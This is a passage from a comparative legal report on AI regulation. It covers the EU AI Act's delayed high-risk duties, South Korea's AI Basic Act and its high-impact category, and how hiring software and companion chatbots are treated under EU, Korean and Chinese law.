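The main official reason for the delay is that preparations were unfinished. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then a new one in August 2025. The European Parliament briefing reports that by late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities and the system for approving notified bodies.

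The lack of harmonised standards is a serious problem because so much of the Act depends on words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". Without a standard, a company can spend heavily on testing and still learn from a regulator that it ran the wrong tests. Providers of biometric systems must also go to a notified body if they have no harmonised standards or common specifications to follow, and few such bodies would have been ready in August 2026.

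Article 41 of the Act provides a remedy for late standards by allowing the Commission to issue common specifications itself when the standards bodies miss their deadline. But the preamble to the Omnibus lists those specifications, along with guidance, among the things that were late. EU institutions were therefore partly responsible for the emergency that justified the delay. That is no reason to punish companies, but it weakens the suggestion that nothing else could have been done.

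Cost was another reason. The Commission now puts the added cost of certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), a second-hand report on a news site. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it gave lower estimates of about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average €170,000 system to meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study had multiplied the estimated staff time for each task by an average wage. It put the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000.

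These figures measure different things, so they don't show that costs have tripled. Estimates of added cost leave out what a careful company would spend anyway, so they depend heavily on how careful companies are assumed to be. Each firm needs only one quality system, so a company with 50 products can spread the cost across them, while a start-up with one product has to recover it all from that product. This is a better argument for helping small firms than for delaying the duties of large ones. All of these figures are forecasts, since nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties.

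Supporters also cited competitiveness, which is the weakest of the three reasons. Extra time helps European companies if they use it to comply more cheaply, with standards available, but as Mills notes, it does not otherwise reduce the work. Foreign companies selling in the EU get the same extension, so the delay gives European firms no advantage over them in the EU market.

Digital rights groups opposed the postponement because it leaves people exposed to systems that the legislature has already judged risky. For 16 more months, a lender or a school can use AI to make decisions about people without the checks, records and human oversight that the Act requires. Those people still have some protection. EU privacy law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, discrimination law covers decisions made by machines as well as by people, and the Act's bans apply. But these rules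 mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong, while the high-risk duties are meant to catch faulty systems before they affect anyone.

The exemption for existing systems strengthens the groups' case, because a later starting date gives more systems time to reach the market and qualify. Companies that frequently update their products will lose the exemption fairly soon, so it will last longest for products that nobody improves, which seems to serve neither safety nor innovation.

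Other critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, consider the high-risk requirements excessive. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. This is a little unfair to the changes on machinery and safety components, which may take some products out of the high-risk duties or move them to other laws. But it is accurate about Annex III, where a company that found the duties for an essay marker too heavy in July 2026 will face nearly the same duties in December 2027.

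The EU passed a broad statute before its technical standards existed, and then had to postpone the part that depended on them. This offers some support to those who advise China's drafters to be patient. But the Act's bans needed no technical standards and have applied since February 2025, so a legislature can pass some rules before everything is ready.

A second postponement is possible. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once it found that standards and other support were in place, and no later than the current dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which make planning easier for companies. If the main standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, lawmakers will have to pass another amendment or let the duties begin without them.

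## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean companies have had legal duties for high-impact AI since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for high-risk systems are due to begin. Few have felt much effect so far. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, reads "high-impact" narrowly and has put off fines for at least a year.

### Nineteen bills and a promise to fix the result later

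The National Assembly's science committee merged 19 bills into the text that lawmakers passed on 26 December 2024. In the first attempt, members of the previous Assembly had proposed 11 bills, and a subcommittee approved a combined version in February 2023. That version contained a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

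The new Assembly dropped the principle. It also changed "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that lapsed a few weeks later. At the last committee stage, the chairman argued for passing the bill first and fixing any defects by amendment, which is nearly the opposite of Zhi Zhenfeng's advice to Chinese lawmakers. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law earlier that month and had since been impeached, but the bill passed with overwhelming support from both main parties, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

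*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is the fullest account of this history. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and now belongs to a division of the presidential council that wants the Act amended, so this is a participant's account. In Park's account, ministry officials mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and have said informally that they could not have won over civic groups and progressive lawmakers without some regulation. The Act accordingly has more provisions on promotion than on regulation.

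### Who has to comply

The Act defines AI very broadly, as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgment (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). Its definition of an "AI system" is closer to the EU's because it depends on the ability to infer results such as predictions and decisions. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, urged the Assembly to narrow the definition of AI in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025).

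The Act reaches conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and exempts AI for defence and national security. A foreign operator must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets any one of four conditions in the enforcement decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year,
- AI-related revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million),
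- an average of at least a million users in Korea in the last three months of the previous year, or
- an earlier fine under the Act.

The Toronto company with the essay-marking program would probably fall below all four thresholds. It would still have to obey the Act, but it would not have to appoint a representative in Korea. In the EU, it would need a representative whatever its size.

Most duties fall on "AI business operators", which can include public bodies as well as companies. The two kinds are development operators, which develop AI and provide it to others, and utilization operators, which use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these terms do not match the EU's "provider" and "deployer". The warning is necessary because the Korean law firm Shin & Kim translates "utilization operator" as "AI deployer" in its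 English summary.

The difference affects people who are subject to AI decisions. Suppose a software company develops a loan-screening program, a reseller sells it to a bank, and the bank uses it to turn down an applicant. Under the EU Act, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and both have duties that protect the applicant. The Korean ministry's guidelines treat the developer as both kinds of operator, the reseller as a utilization operator, and the bank as only a "user", defined as someone who receives an AI product or service. Most of the Korean Act's protections are for users, so the developer and the reseller must protect the bank. Those protections don't cover the applicant, who is neither an operator nor a user.

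According to Park, the ministry chose this reading because it was worried about burdening every industry that uses AI. A court could reject that reading, because the guidelines do not bind judges and the phrase "by use of" in the definition of a utilization operator fits a bank better than a reseller.

The law is even less clear if the bank builds the program itself. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that such a bank could claim to provide loans, not AI, and so to be neither kind of operator. It might then conclude that it need not even tell applicants about the program, and people who don't know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang said that the law should rule this reading out, not that in-house AI is exempt.

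Big business fears the opposite, that the Act will cover in-house systems. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the rules and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI for customers. The guidelines lend more support to Kang's concern that in-house systems might escape the Act, since they exclude companies that use AI internally to develop their own products or services. But an internal tool that drafts memos and one that refuses loans are both "in-house", and a rule based on the effect on outsiders would separate them better than one based on who receives the software.

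### What counts as high-impact

A system is high-impact if it operates in a field on the Act's list and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry's January 2026 guideline narrows most of these fields.

| Field in the Act | What the guideline counts |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water | Fully automated supply |
| Healthcare services | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
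| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loans | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Self-driving cars that need no human driver in set conditions; self-navigating ships and aircraft; trains; certain traffic and safety systems |
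| Decisions by public bodies, such as eligibility for services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, rank or cost |
| Assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

An eleventh item lets the government add fields by decree if AI in them could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The European Commission can add uses only within the EU's eight areas, so Korea could respond faster to harm in an unlisted field.

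The Act's list of high-impact uses covers much of the same ground as the EU's list, with some gaps. The entry on schools does not cover universities, so a program that marks undergraduate essays would be high-impact only if it fell under a more general entry, such as the one on decisions about a person's rights. The list also has no separate entry for migration or the courts. The Act does not include a list of banned practices, although civic groups had wanted one.

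The second condition, significant effect, is harder to apply. When the ministry published a draft of the enforcement decree in November 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that officials would weigh the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential for violating basic rights. None of these has a numerical threshold. Kang's examples at the seminar were insurance pricing and automated share trading, which can cost people a lot of money but are not named in the Act. Personnel decisions after hiring are another unclear case.

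In several fields, the guideline usually excludes a system from the category if a person makes the final decision. This rule is simple and reflects the reasonable idea that a machine acting alone is more dangerous than one whose work somebody checks. But it depends on the person actually checking, and a hurried clerk may approve every recommendation. For loan reviews, the test is instead how much the AI affects the review. Kang noted that when an employee consults an AI score, there are no clear criteria for judging how far the score determined the outcome.

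The ministry acknowledged in January that few systems apart from self-driving cars currently qualified as high-impact AI, and described the rules as preparation for future risks. However, the enforcement decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the operator's duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. The same exemption covers digital medical products, nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships. This avoids duplicate rules, but it means that few or none of the duties in the high-impact chapter may apply to self-driving cars, the ministry's clearest example. The EU and China also regulate self-driving cars largely through vehicle or traffic law.

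### Asking the ministry

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether its AI is high-impact before providing a product or service. An operator that is unsure may ask the ministry to confirm. The ministry can consult a committee of experts, and the November 2025 draft of the decree gave it 30 days to reply. The ministry's guideline gives criteria and examples for each field, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes.

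A provider in the EU has to decide for itself whether its Annex III system qualifies for an exception, while a provider in Korea can get an official answer on its system's status within weeks. This could be very useful to a start-up with one product and no lawyer.

The confirmation procedure is weak because companies don't have to use it. A company with a borderline system may prefer its own optimistic judgment to an official one that brings new duties, especially while the ministry is not issuing fines. Foreign firms had other doubts. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, listed the process for deciding which systems are high-impact among its "serious concerns" with the draft decree. The confirmation procedure was one of the five most disputed issues in the public comments that the ministry summarized in December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement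 decree to be finalized soon* (2025).

### The operator's duties

Article 34 sets out five main duties for operators that provide high-impact AI, and the ministry's guideline divides the work of meeting them between the two kinds of operator.

| Duty | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifying, analysing and dealing with risks; setting up a team for this | Both |
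| Explanation | Explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as technically feasible | The developer prepares the information; the utilization operator draws up and carries out the policy |
| User protection | Managing data, testing, monitoring the system in use, collecting feedback | Mostly both; the developer alone for the design of the algorithm |
| Human supervision | Deciding when and how people step in; regular inspections; training | Both |
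| Records | Keeping documents that show what the operator did | Both |

A company that sells exam-grading software to secondary schools, for example, would need a plan for the ways the software could fail and a means for teachers to intervene. It would also have to be able to explain what earns marks in an answer and, in outline, which exam papers the software was trained on. The draft decree would have made operators publish their main measures, except for trade secrets.

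These five duties resemble the EU's list for high-risk providers, and the ministry says it drew on the EU Act, along with American and Korean guidance. But under the Korean act, a company needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or entry in a public database before it starts selling. The ministry can specify the duties in more detail, but Article 34 lets it only "recommend" that operators follow those details. An operator that has already taken equivalent measures counts as having complied.

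Park objects that the guideline sets much the same requirements for every system, although different systems need different safeguards. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria for the decision, while people who live near a power station benefit more from safety standards, test procedures and incident logs. The right kind of human supervision also varies. For decisions about people's rights, somebody should approve each result, and the organisation using the system is best placed to arrange that. For a fast-moving physical system, it is more realistic to have a person monitor it and intervene in an emergency, and the developer has to build in the means to do so.

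The division of labour also creates practical problems. Because the ministry counts deployers as users, it has given developers and resellers work that the EU leaves to deployers, such as monitoring a system in daily use. Developers often have no access to their customers' operations. A developer that has released its model openly online may not know who its customers are, yet under the guideline it should give them information and training. The guidelines also leave unclear whether the makers of general-purpose models are responsible when someone else builds a high-impact system on them.

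**Impact assessment.** Article 35 requires operators only to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on people's basic rights before providing the product. The ministry cannot issue an order or a fine if an operator doesn't. The law instead creates an incentive by requiring public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to products that have been assessed. This may work for companies that sell to the government, but it gives a company that sells only to banks little reason to do an assessment.

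The guidelines assign the task to the utilization operator, which may be a reseller that has never met the people affected and has to imagine how its customers will use the product. In the EU, the Lyon university would do the task itself. Article 35 is also the only provision on high-impact AI written for everyone a system affects, and the only one operators can ignore without penalty.

(High-impact AI also comes under the Act's rules on notifying users. Separate safety duties apply to systems above a threshold of training compute.)

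### A year without fines

The ministry will not normally investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines for at least the first year. It will make exceptions for serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. The September 2025 draft of the decree mentioned a possible grace period, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. By November, Asia Business Daily was reporting a minimum of one year, during which the ministry would advise companies and use their feedback to improve its notices and guidelines.

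The grace period lasts "at least" one year, so it could extend past 22 January 2027, when the first year ends. As of early December 2026 it was still running, and the ministry does not appear to have announced an end date.

In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a former scientist on the Assembly's science committee, introduced a bill to delay the duties by three years, but it did not win enough support in the committee. The Human Rights Commission urged caution about any postponement. EU lawmakers postponed the start of their high-risk duties, whereas Korean companies already have duties but normal enforcement has not begun. This gives the companies time to practise, and the ministry can still act if somebody dies. It also leaves them less certain than a European company with a fixed date, because officials decide when normal enforcement begins.

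The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so the end of the grace period may not worry large companies much. It could matter more to start-ups, or to any company that fears an order to suspend its service.

### What companies have asked

Requests to the ministry's support desk are the best evidence of how the first year has gone. The desk had received 461 online requests for advice by late September 2026, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency, mainly how to tell people that AI is in use or label what it produces, and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact.

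Companies have asked many questions about a category that supposedly contains few systems, which suggests they are not confident that their own systems fall outside it. Many may only have wanted reassurance, however, and 461 requests in eight months is a modest number for a law that covers the whole economy. The number of formal confirmations issued under Article 33 would be a better measure, since calling a help desk commits a company to nothing, but the ministry seems not to have published it.

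There is less evidence on how well companies have prepared. Park cites a December 2025 report from the Startup Alliance, an industry group, in which start-ups said that the Act placed an undue burden on them, that they knew little about it and that they were not ready for it. The ministry did not issue the final decree and guidelines until 21 and 22 January, so companies had at most a day to read them before the Act took effect. Kang later told the November seminar that some companies were considering going further than the law requires, by creating their own "medium-risk" class for services that are not high-impact but could still harm consumers.

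Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has praised Korea for emphasizing guidance over punishment in the first year and called its law a reference for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services in Korea, so it has a commercial interest in a regulator that doesn't issue fines. The praise is fair, but a year with almost no enforcement cannot show whether the law's duties prevent harm.

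### Too vague, or too weak?

Start-ups and their lawyers complain mostly about uncertainty. A company has to decide in advance whether its system has a "significant effect", and Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Electronic Times that the answer can depend on one's point of view. Sun wants the test in the Act or in binding regulations, which companies can rely on, rather than in ministerial notices. Resellers, many of them small firms, also object that the ministry's reading makes them responsible for protecting customers, such as hospitals and large employers, that have more money and more control over how the system works.

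Civic groups think the Act protects the wrong people. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said in a statement the day after it took effect that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. They had campaigned for a law closer to the EU's. The Human Rights Commission, a state body, made a similar criticism in December 2025 when it called for a decree that did more to protect human dignity.

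Park's agreement strengthens their case, because Park disagrees with them about nearly everything else. Park considers the EU's approach excessive and would prefer separate rules for separate uses of AI, but also finds that the Act ends up protecting hospitals, railway companies and employers while neglecting patients, passengers and job applicants. Businesses can protect themselves through contracts with their suppliers, but a patient has no contract with the company that made the hospital's software.

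Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act also does not deal adequately with compensation or with how to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that run their systems. The problem is worse with AI agents, which can take many steps in a short time. Jeong wants records detailed enough to reconstruct what went wrong. Jeong also wants to decide in advance which actions need human approval, since checking only at the end may be too late and checking every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jeong warned against adding rules merely because somebody expects a problem, and wants the government to assess the effects of any new regulation first.

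The ministry's general reply to companies is that it has kept to the "minimum necessary regulation" and that the Act manages risk without overregulating. It can cite the guidelines, the support desk and the grace period. It has offered less to those who worry about affected people. One guideline recommends that operators consider them when the user is not the person directly affected. This is sensible but adds to the confusion, because the Act, read literally, gives companies no duties to such people, and companies that follow the guideline have to guess how much consideration is enough.

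IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, an article on the September 2025 draft of the decree, concluded that the government had made the Act's regulatory side "largely symbolic" by delaying its consequences and narrowing its scope. This is too strong for the safety and transparency duties but close to the truth for high-impact AI. A clear statement that a bank has duties towards its loan applicants would address both complaints, because it would relieve resellers of work they cannot do and give applicants somebody to hold responsible. The banks, hospitals and employers that the ministry has so far left out would lose by it.

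### Amendments so far

The Assembly changed the Act before it took effect, through an amendment dated 20 January 2026. Provisions that seem to come from that amendment have applied since 21 July. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), they require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they provide for support to groups who are vulnerable in their dealings with AI. ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved a further amendment on 13 October to open up more training data from government projects. Neither amendment clarifies the test for high-impact AI.

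The pressure for deeper changes comes partly from inside the government. In an action plan completed in February 2026, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which exists under the Act, found that the Act's regulatory provisions and their draft rules lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' laws. The council had considered postponing the Act, but settled for amending it afterwards because there was too little time to consult the Assembly.

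On 6 November the council also decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new AI laws, with a separate law for defence, according to the journalist 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, Electronic Times reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026).

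Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would require operators to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and others would ease or redistribute the labelling duties.

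A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would expand the high-impact list to include AI that strongly influences job placement, work allocation or personnel management. This addresses one of the gaps Kang described. But as the ministry now interprets the Act, an employer that buys such a system is a user, and the seller's duties would mainly protect the employer. Unless the Assembly also changes who counts as an operator, the bill may do little for workers.

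## A hiring system under the three systems

In the EU, South Korea and China, a job applicant ranked and rejected by software must currently rely mainly on privacy and discrimination law. The EU AI Act's duties for hiring software begin only in December 2027, the Korean ministry's guideline leaves most hiring software outside the high-impact category, and none of China's AI rules was written for such software.

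Suppose one firm sells a program that reads CVs and written answers, gives each applicant a score out of 100 and ranks them. Supermarket chains in Lille, Busan and Chengdu use it to hire store managers. Each receives 400 applications, and its recruiter chooses whom to interview from the top 20. The recruiter could open the other 380 but almost never does. This matters legally because several of the rules depend on whether a decision was fully automated.

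### The EU: high-risk even with a recruiter

Annex III of the AI Act lists AI for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, includes a program much like this one, which gives recruiters scores and a shortlist such as the "top 5 candidates". The Commission classes it as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The program also profiles people, so its maker cannot use the exceptions in Article 6(3).

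The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement cannot change what any AI system is for, so it matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has finished. The maker could not avoid the high-risk classification by writing "a recruiter must confirm every result" in the manual. Splitting the program into a CV reader and a scorer would not avoid it either, because the Commission would assess the two together.

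Some related tools are not high-risk. A tool that schedules interviews is exempt, and so is one that checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the category if only the jobseeker sees the results. But if an employment agency's caseworkers use similar software to match the same jobseeker with vacancies, it is high-risk. The calculation may be identical, but the jobseeker can ignore a bad suggestion from a private tool, whereas they may never hear of a vacancy that the agency's tool ranked low.

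From December 2027, the maker will have the provider's duties, including testing for bias and a conformity assessment that it carries out itself. The chain in Lille will be the deployer and, like the university in Lyon, must monitor the program and assign competent people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to:

- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative,
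- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and
- tell applicants that it uses the program, and tell affected staff and their representatives beforehand if it uses the program on them.

According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice to applicants should also cover the program's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The chain would not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights. That duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers for certain uses, according to VDE, a German engineering association. A public hospital hiring nurses would therefore have to do an assessment that a supermarket can skip, although a wrongful rejection harms the applicant equally in both cases.

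A rejected applicant may ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Article 86 does not give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the application. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks the Commission to encourage explanations before anyone requests them. It also asks for a clear route from an unanswered request to a formal complaint. Unrequested explanations would help applicants who do not know their rights, though employers would probably send a standard paragraph.

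### What the applicant in Lille has now

Article 86 of the AI Act probably won't help the applicant until the high-risk classification applies. Until then, the applicant's best tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An employer may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

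The chain might reply that its recruiter makes the decisions. This argument became weaker in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rejection of the 380 people whose applications nobody opened was probably an automated decision.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR also gives a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, wrote shortly before the AI Act's adoption that opinion had shifted towards recognising one. In February 2025 the Court confirmed that people can ask how an automated system used their data to reach a particular result.

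The AI Act already bans inferring emotions at work. In the Commission's view this covers recruitment, so the maker could not add a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. National law may go further, because the Act allows rules that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. Complaining to an AI regulator may be harder. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in summer 2026 that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points.

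Some applicants may never benefit from the new duties. The exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", which include employers as well as makers. If the maker sells the program before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, a private employer could apparently keep using it without giving applicants the notice the AI Act requires.

### South Korea: an evaluation that may not count

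The AI Basic Act's high-impact list includes judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, and names hiring as an example. A ranking is plainly an evaluation, but the ministry's guideline counts only fully automated hiring, so the program in Busan is probably not high-impact as long as a recruiter chooses among the top 20. One could argue, though, that hiring was fully automated for the other 380 people, since the recruiter didn't choose among them.

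A court might well take that view, because the ministry added the full-automation condition, which is not in the Act's own definition. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) summarises that definition.

The supermarket would not be a regulated operator even if the program were ruled high-impact, because it is like the bank that buys loan-screening software. Shin & Kim gives a similar example from the content industry, where a company that makes its own videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user. The maker's duties would therefore protect the supermarket rather than the applicant.

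Korea's privacy law fills part of the gap because it applies to any organisation that handles personal data. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024). The privacy regulator's draft standards of May 2024 also covered requests for review. Employers must publish the criteria and procedures they use for such decisions.

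There are two ways around these rights. An applicant who consents loses the right to refuse, and few people who need a job will withhold consent. The recruiter's brief look at the top 20 may also mean that the decision was not fully automated, in which case the rights would not apply. Korea's fair hiring law bars employers with at least 30 workers from asking for irrelevant details such as an applicant's home region, marital status or family wealth. This keeps some data out of the program, but a school's name can still indicate where an applicant grew up.

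### China: the article on automated decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since 1 November 2021 and binds any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The supermarket in Chengdu is therefore responsible to its applicants. A maker that only processes CVs for the supermarket acts under the supermarket's supervision. If the maker kept the CVs to improve its product, it would take on the full duties itself.

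Article 24 requires the supermarket to make its automated decision-making transparent and the results fair and impartial. If a decision has a major impact on an applicant's rights or interests, the applicant may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law does not define "major impact", but being turned down for a job would probably qualify.

The duty to produce fair results is broader than most of the EU AI Act, which mainly prescribes procedures. It is also vague, because Article 24 has no test of fairness, and its most specific ban, on unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of trade, suits online shops better than employers. The right to refuse is incomplete because the article does not specify what happens after an applicant refuses. A careful employer would ask somebody to read the application, but another might treat the refusal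 as a withdrawal.

Before using the program, the supermarket must assess whether its purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, how it could affect applicants, and whether the safeguards match the risk (Articles 55 and 56). It must keep a report of the assessment for at least three years, but no official has to approve it. The supermarket must also tell applicants why and how it will use their data. It will probably ask for their consent, since the law's exception for personnel management depends on workplace rules and collective contracts, which apply more clearly to employees than to applicants.

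An applicant can sue if the supermarket rejects a request for an explanation. If the applicant claims damages, the supermarket has to prove that it was not at fault, as it would under EU and Korean privacy law. This rule is better for the applicant than the general rule in the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI.

Applicants with evidence of discrimination can also sue under the Employment Promotion Law, which bans it on grounds such as ethnicity, sex and religion. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered a hotel company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to Yan Jialin, whom it had rejected for coming from Henan province. The company had recorded that reason in a recruitment app. A ranking program could put applicants from Henan at the bottom without recording a reason.

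China's algorithm rules add little protection for job applicants. The 2022 provisions would cover a recruitment app that ranks jobs or candidates for its users, but neither they nor the generative AI measures probably cover a hiring program that a supermarket runs internally. The protections for couriers help only people who already have work.

No current national AI rule appears to require the maker to test the program for bias before selling it, warn employers about where it performs badly, or keep technical records for a regulator. None appears to require the supermarket to train its recruiter or give the recruiter authority to overrule the ranking.

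### The three applicants compared

| | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | High-risk, even if a recruiter decides | High-impact only if hiring is fully automated, in the ministry's reading | No AI risk category; privacy law covers automated decisions |
| **Checks before use** | Now: employer's data protection assessment. From December 2027: maker's testing and conformity assessment | Maker checks whether the program is high-impact; if it is, risk management follows | Employer's impact assessment |
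| **Notice** | Now: privacy notice. From December 2027: notice that the employer uses high-risk AI | AI Basic Act notice goes to the employer; privacy law requires published criteria for fully automated decisions | Privacy notice and a general duty of transparency |
| **Explanation** | Now: under the GDPR. From December 2027: also under Article 86 | For fully automated decisions | For automated decisions with a major impact |
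| **Human review** | Now: on request, if the decision was solely automated. From December 2027: trained overseer | Refusal or review of a fully automated decision, with exceptions | Right to refuse a solely automated decision |
| **Remedy** | Privacy complaint, damages or discrimination claim; AI complaint once the duties apply | Privacy complaint, damages or discrimination claim | Privacy complaint, damages or discrimination claim |

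### Purpose, automation and a Chinese law

The EU classifies the program by its purpose, whereas the Korean guideline and several of the privacy rights depend on how much the machine did alone. An employer can easily change that by having a recruiter click through the ranking, and the 380 people at the bottom would be no better off. The EU's test is therefore harder to evade, but it also makes fewer distinctions. A careful employer whose recruiters read every application, with the score as one aid, has the same duties as the chain in Lille. The Commission reviewed the Annex III list in May 2026 and saw no need to change it, but employers had no experience of the duties yet.

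Individual rights are of limited use in detecting bias in all three places. If the program scores women five points lower on average, an explanation to one rejected woman will probably not reveal it. Finding the gap requires comparing thousands of results, which usually only the maker or the employer can do. Mandatory testing before sale is therefore the most useful thing the EU AI Act will add to privacy law.

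A comprehensive Chinese law could add the same duty. It could also specify when relying on a ranking counts as an automated decision, and what an employer must do after an applicant refuses one. Chinese officials have not said whether their planned law will do any of this. Among the scholars' proposals, the 2024 draft would help applicants by giving them a right to have a decision remade with human participation, but a lost chance at a job may not be enough to make the hiring program "critical AI". The Zhejiang draft suits this case better because it presumes that employment tasks are high-impact.

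The legislature could make some of these changes by amending Article 24. That would be quicker than passing an AI law, but it would place few duties on the program's maker. A firm that sells the program but never handles an applicant's CV is largely outside the privacy law, so a duty to test its product would have to come from other rules.

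## A companion chatbot under the three systems

Of the three, only China has rules written specifically for companion chatbots, which have been in force since 15 July 2026. The EU and South Korean AI laws mainly require the maker of such a chatbot to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to mark its output.

Suppose an app offers a virtual friend that remembers earlier conversations, speaks aloud and sends lifelike pictures of itself. Its users include a lonely 15-year-old and a 72-year-old widower.

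### China's measures on human-like AI

The CAC published draft measures on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures are departmental rules for services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking, and that provide "sustained emotional interaction". The draft, as Huanqiu published it, covered emotional interaction whether or not it was sustained. The final version exempts customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction.

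Several articles deal with dependence. The company may not use its chatbot to manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or to humour them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer (Article 8). It may not make replacing users' social lives a goal of the service (Article 10). The app must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and if the company notices signs of dependence, it must display a prominent notice that the chatbot is AI (Article 18). When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly and may not try to prolong the conversation (Article 19).

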